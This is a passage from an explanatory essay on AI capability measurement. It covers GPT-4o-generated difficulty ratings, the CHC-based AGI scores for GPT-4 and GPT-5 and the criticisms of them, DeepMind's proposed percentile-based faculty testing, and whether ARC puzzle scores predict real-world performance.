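Nobody could pay people to make nearly 290,000 ratings, so GPT-4o made them. To check its work, five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three people on each, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. They measured agreement with

*r* = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected from random ratings)

If two raters give an item a 3 and a 4, their agreement (*r*) is 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86, so its ratings were usually within one level of the group's.

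This agreement score is weaker evidence than it looks, because two raters who tossed a coin to give each item a 3 or a 4 would average 0.91. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by including at least three items from every level. But the human raters had helped to develop the method, and they found it hard to rate questions beyond their own expertise.

The successful predictions are better evidence that the ratings mean something, though their accuracy may be slightly inflated because GPT-4o, the rater, was also one of the 15 models tested. It may have given high ratings to whatever it found difficult itself, and its results were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88. The effect can't be large, because Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable (0.87), and ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, worked about as well. A small Llama model was a noticeably worse rater, which suggests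 that rating the problems that challenge the best models of 2026 would take a stronger rater than GPT-4o.

Other papers have already reused the approach. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings of items on 16 of the scales to pick small sets that are cheaper to run. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends measurement from what a system can do to what it tends to do.

### Scoring AI on a list of human abilities

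Zhou and colleagues deliberately do not assume that models' abilities divide up as people's do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the human list. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to test for it. Kevin McGrew, who created that model, is among the 33 authors. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points:

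| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The breakdown is more useful than the total. It shows, for example, that GPT-5 could not retain new information from one session to the next, which a high score on a mathematics benchmark would not reveal.

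Critics object mainly to adding the ability scores together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that a plain average lets strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, and adds that models can use a very long prompt to fake a lasting memory. The total also depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57.

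A more basic problem is measurement invariance, or whether the same score reflects the same ability in a model as in a person. It may not on one of the working memory tasks, which is much like digit span. Testing memory across sessions separately helps, because it shows a difference between models and people that digit span does not.

The scheme has no fixed set of items that could leak. Evaluators can test each ability by hand or with the best tests available at the time. But two evaluators may choose different questions and get different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They state that the score does not directly predict automation, so they do not offer it as evidence for premise 4.

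*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes stricter testing. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. They don't combine the results into a total, so a high score on one faculty cannot hide a low score on another.

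The tasks should be private to guard against contamination, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. People and systems should get the same instructions, answer formats and tools, which would remove some of the unfairness in tests like digit span. Testing each faculty in several formats should also keep a quirk of one format from determining the result. None of this guarantees invariance, since a model may still reach its answers differently from people. Burnell and colleagues choose to measure what a system can do, not how it does it.

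The sample should consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education who are otherwise representative of the population. A system at the 50th percentile of this sample would therefore score somewhat higher than the average adult.

The proposal by Burnell and colleagues is still a plan, illustrated with three imaginary systems. They say that good tests are missing for several faculties, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create such tests. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers can check this prediction once they have profiles of real systems.

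### Do puzzle scores track real work?

The evidence is limited. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with their ranking on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores often did not rank higher with users. The puzzle scores were also poor predictors of performance on three practical tests, which involved answering science questions, picking out names and other details from text, and solving programming problems.

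These comparisons count against the idea that ARC scores measure a general ability that improves everything a model does. But users' votes also reflect tone and style, and answering science questions is only a small part of anyone's job. The samples are also small, and with ten models, an observed correlation of .3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.4 to .8.

A high correlation could mislead too, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. The useful question is whether a puzzle score adds anything to what ordinary benchmarks already reveal. Suppose that, across many models, puzzle scores correlate at .6 with performance at work and at .8 with a benchmark average, while the benchmark average correlates at .75 with performance at work. The correlation that remains between puzzles and work, among models with the same benchmark average, is proportional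 to

.6 − (.8 × .75) = 0

In this case the puzzles would add nothing, even though their correlation with work is well above the .22 that researchers found between people's test scores and job performance.

To find the real figures, researchers would need dozens of models from about the same time, their scores on both kinds of test, and their results on a private set of complete work tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Burnell and colleagues recommend that a company with a particular job in mind test the system on that job, whatever the system's cognitive profile.
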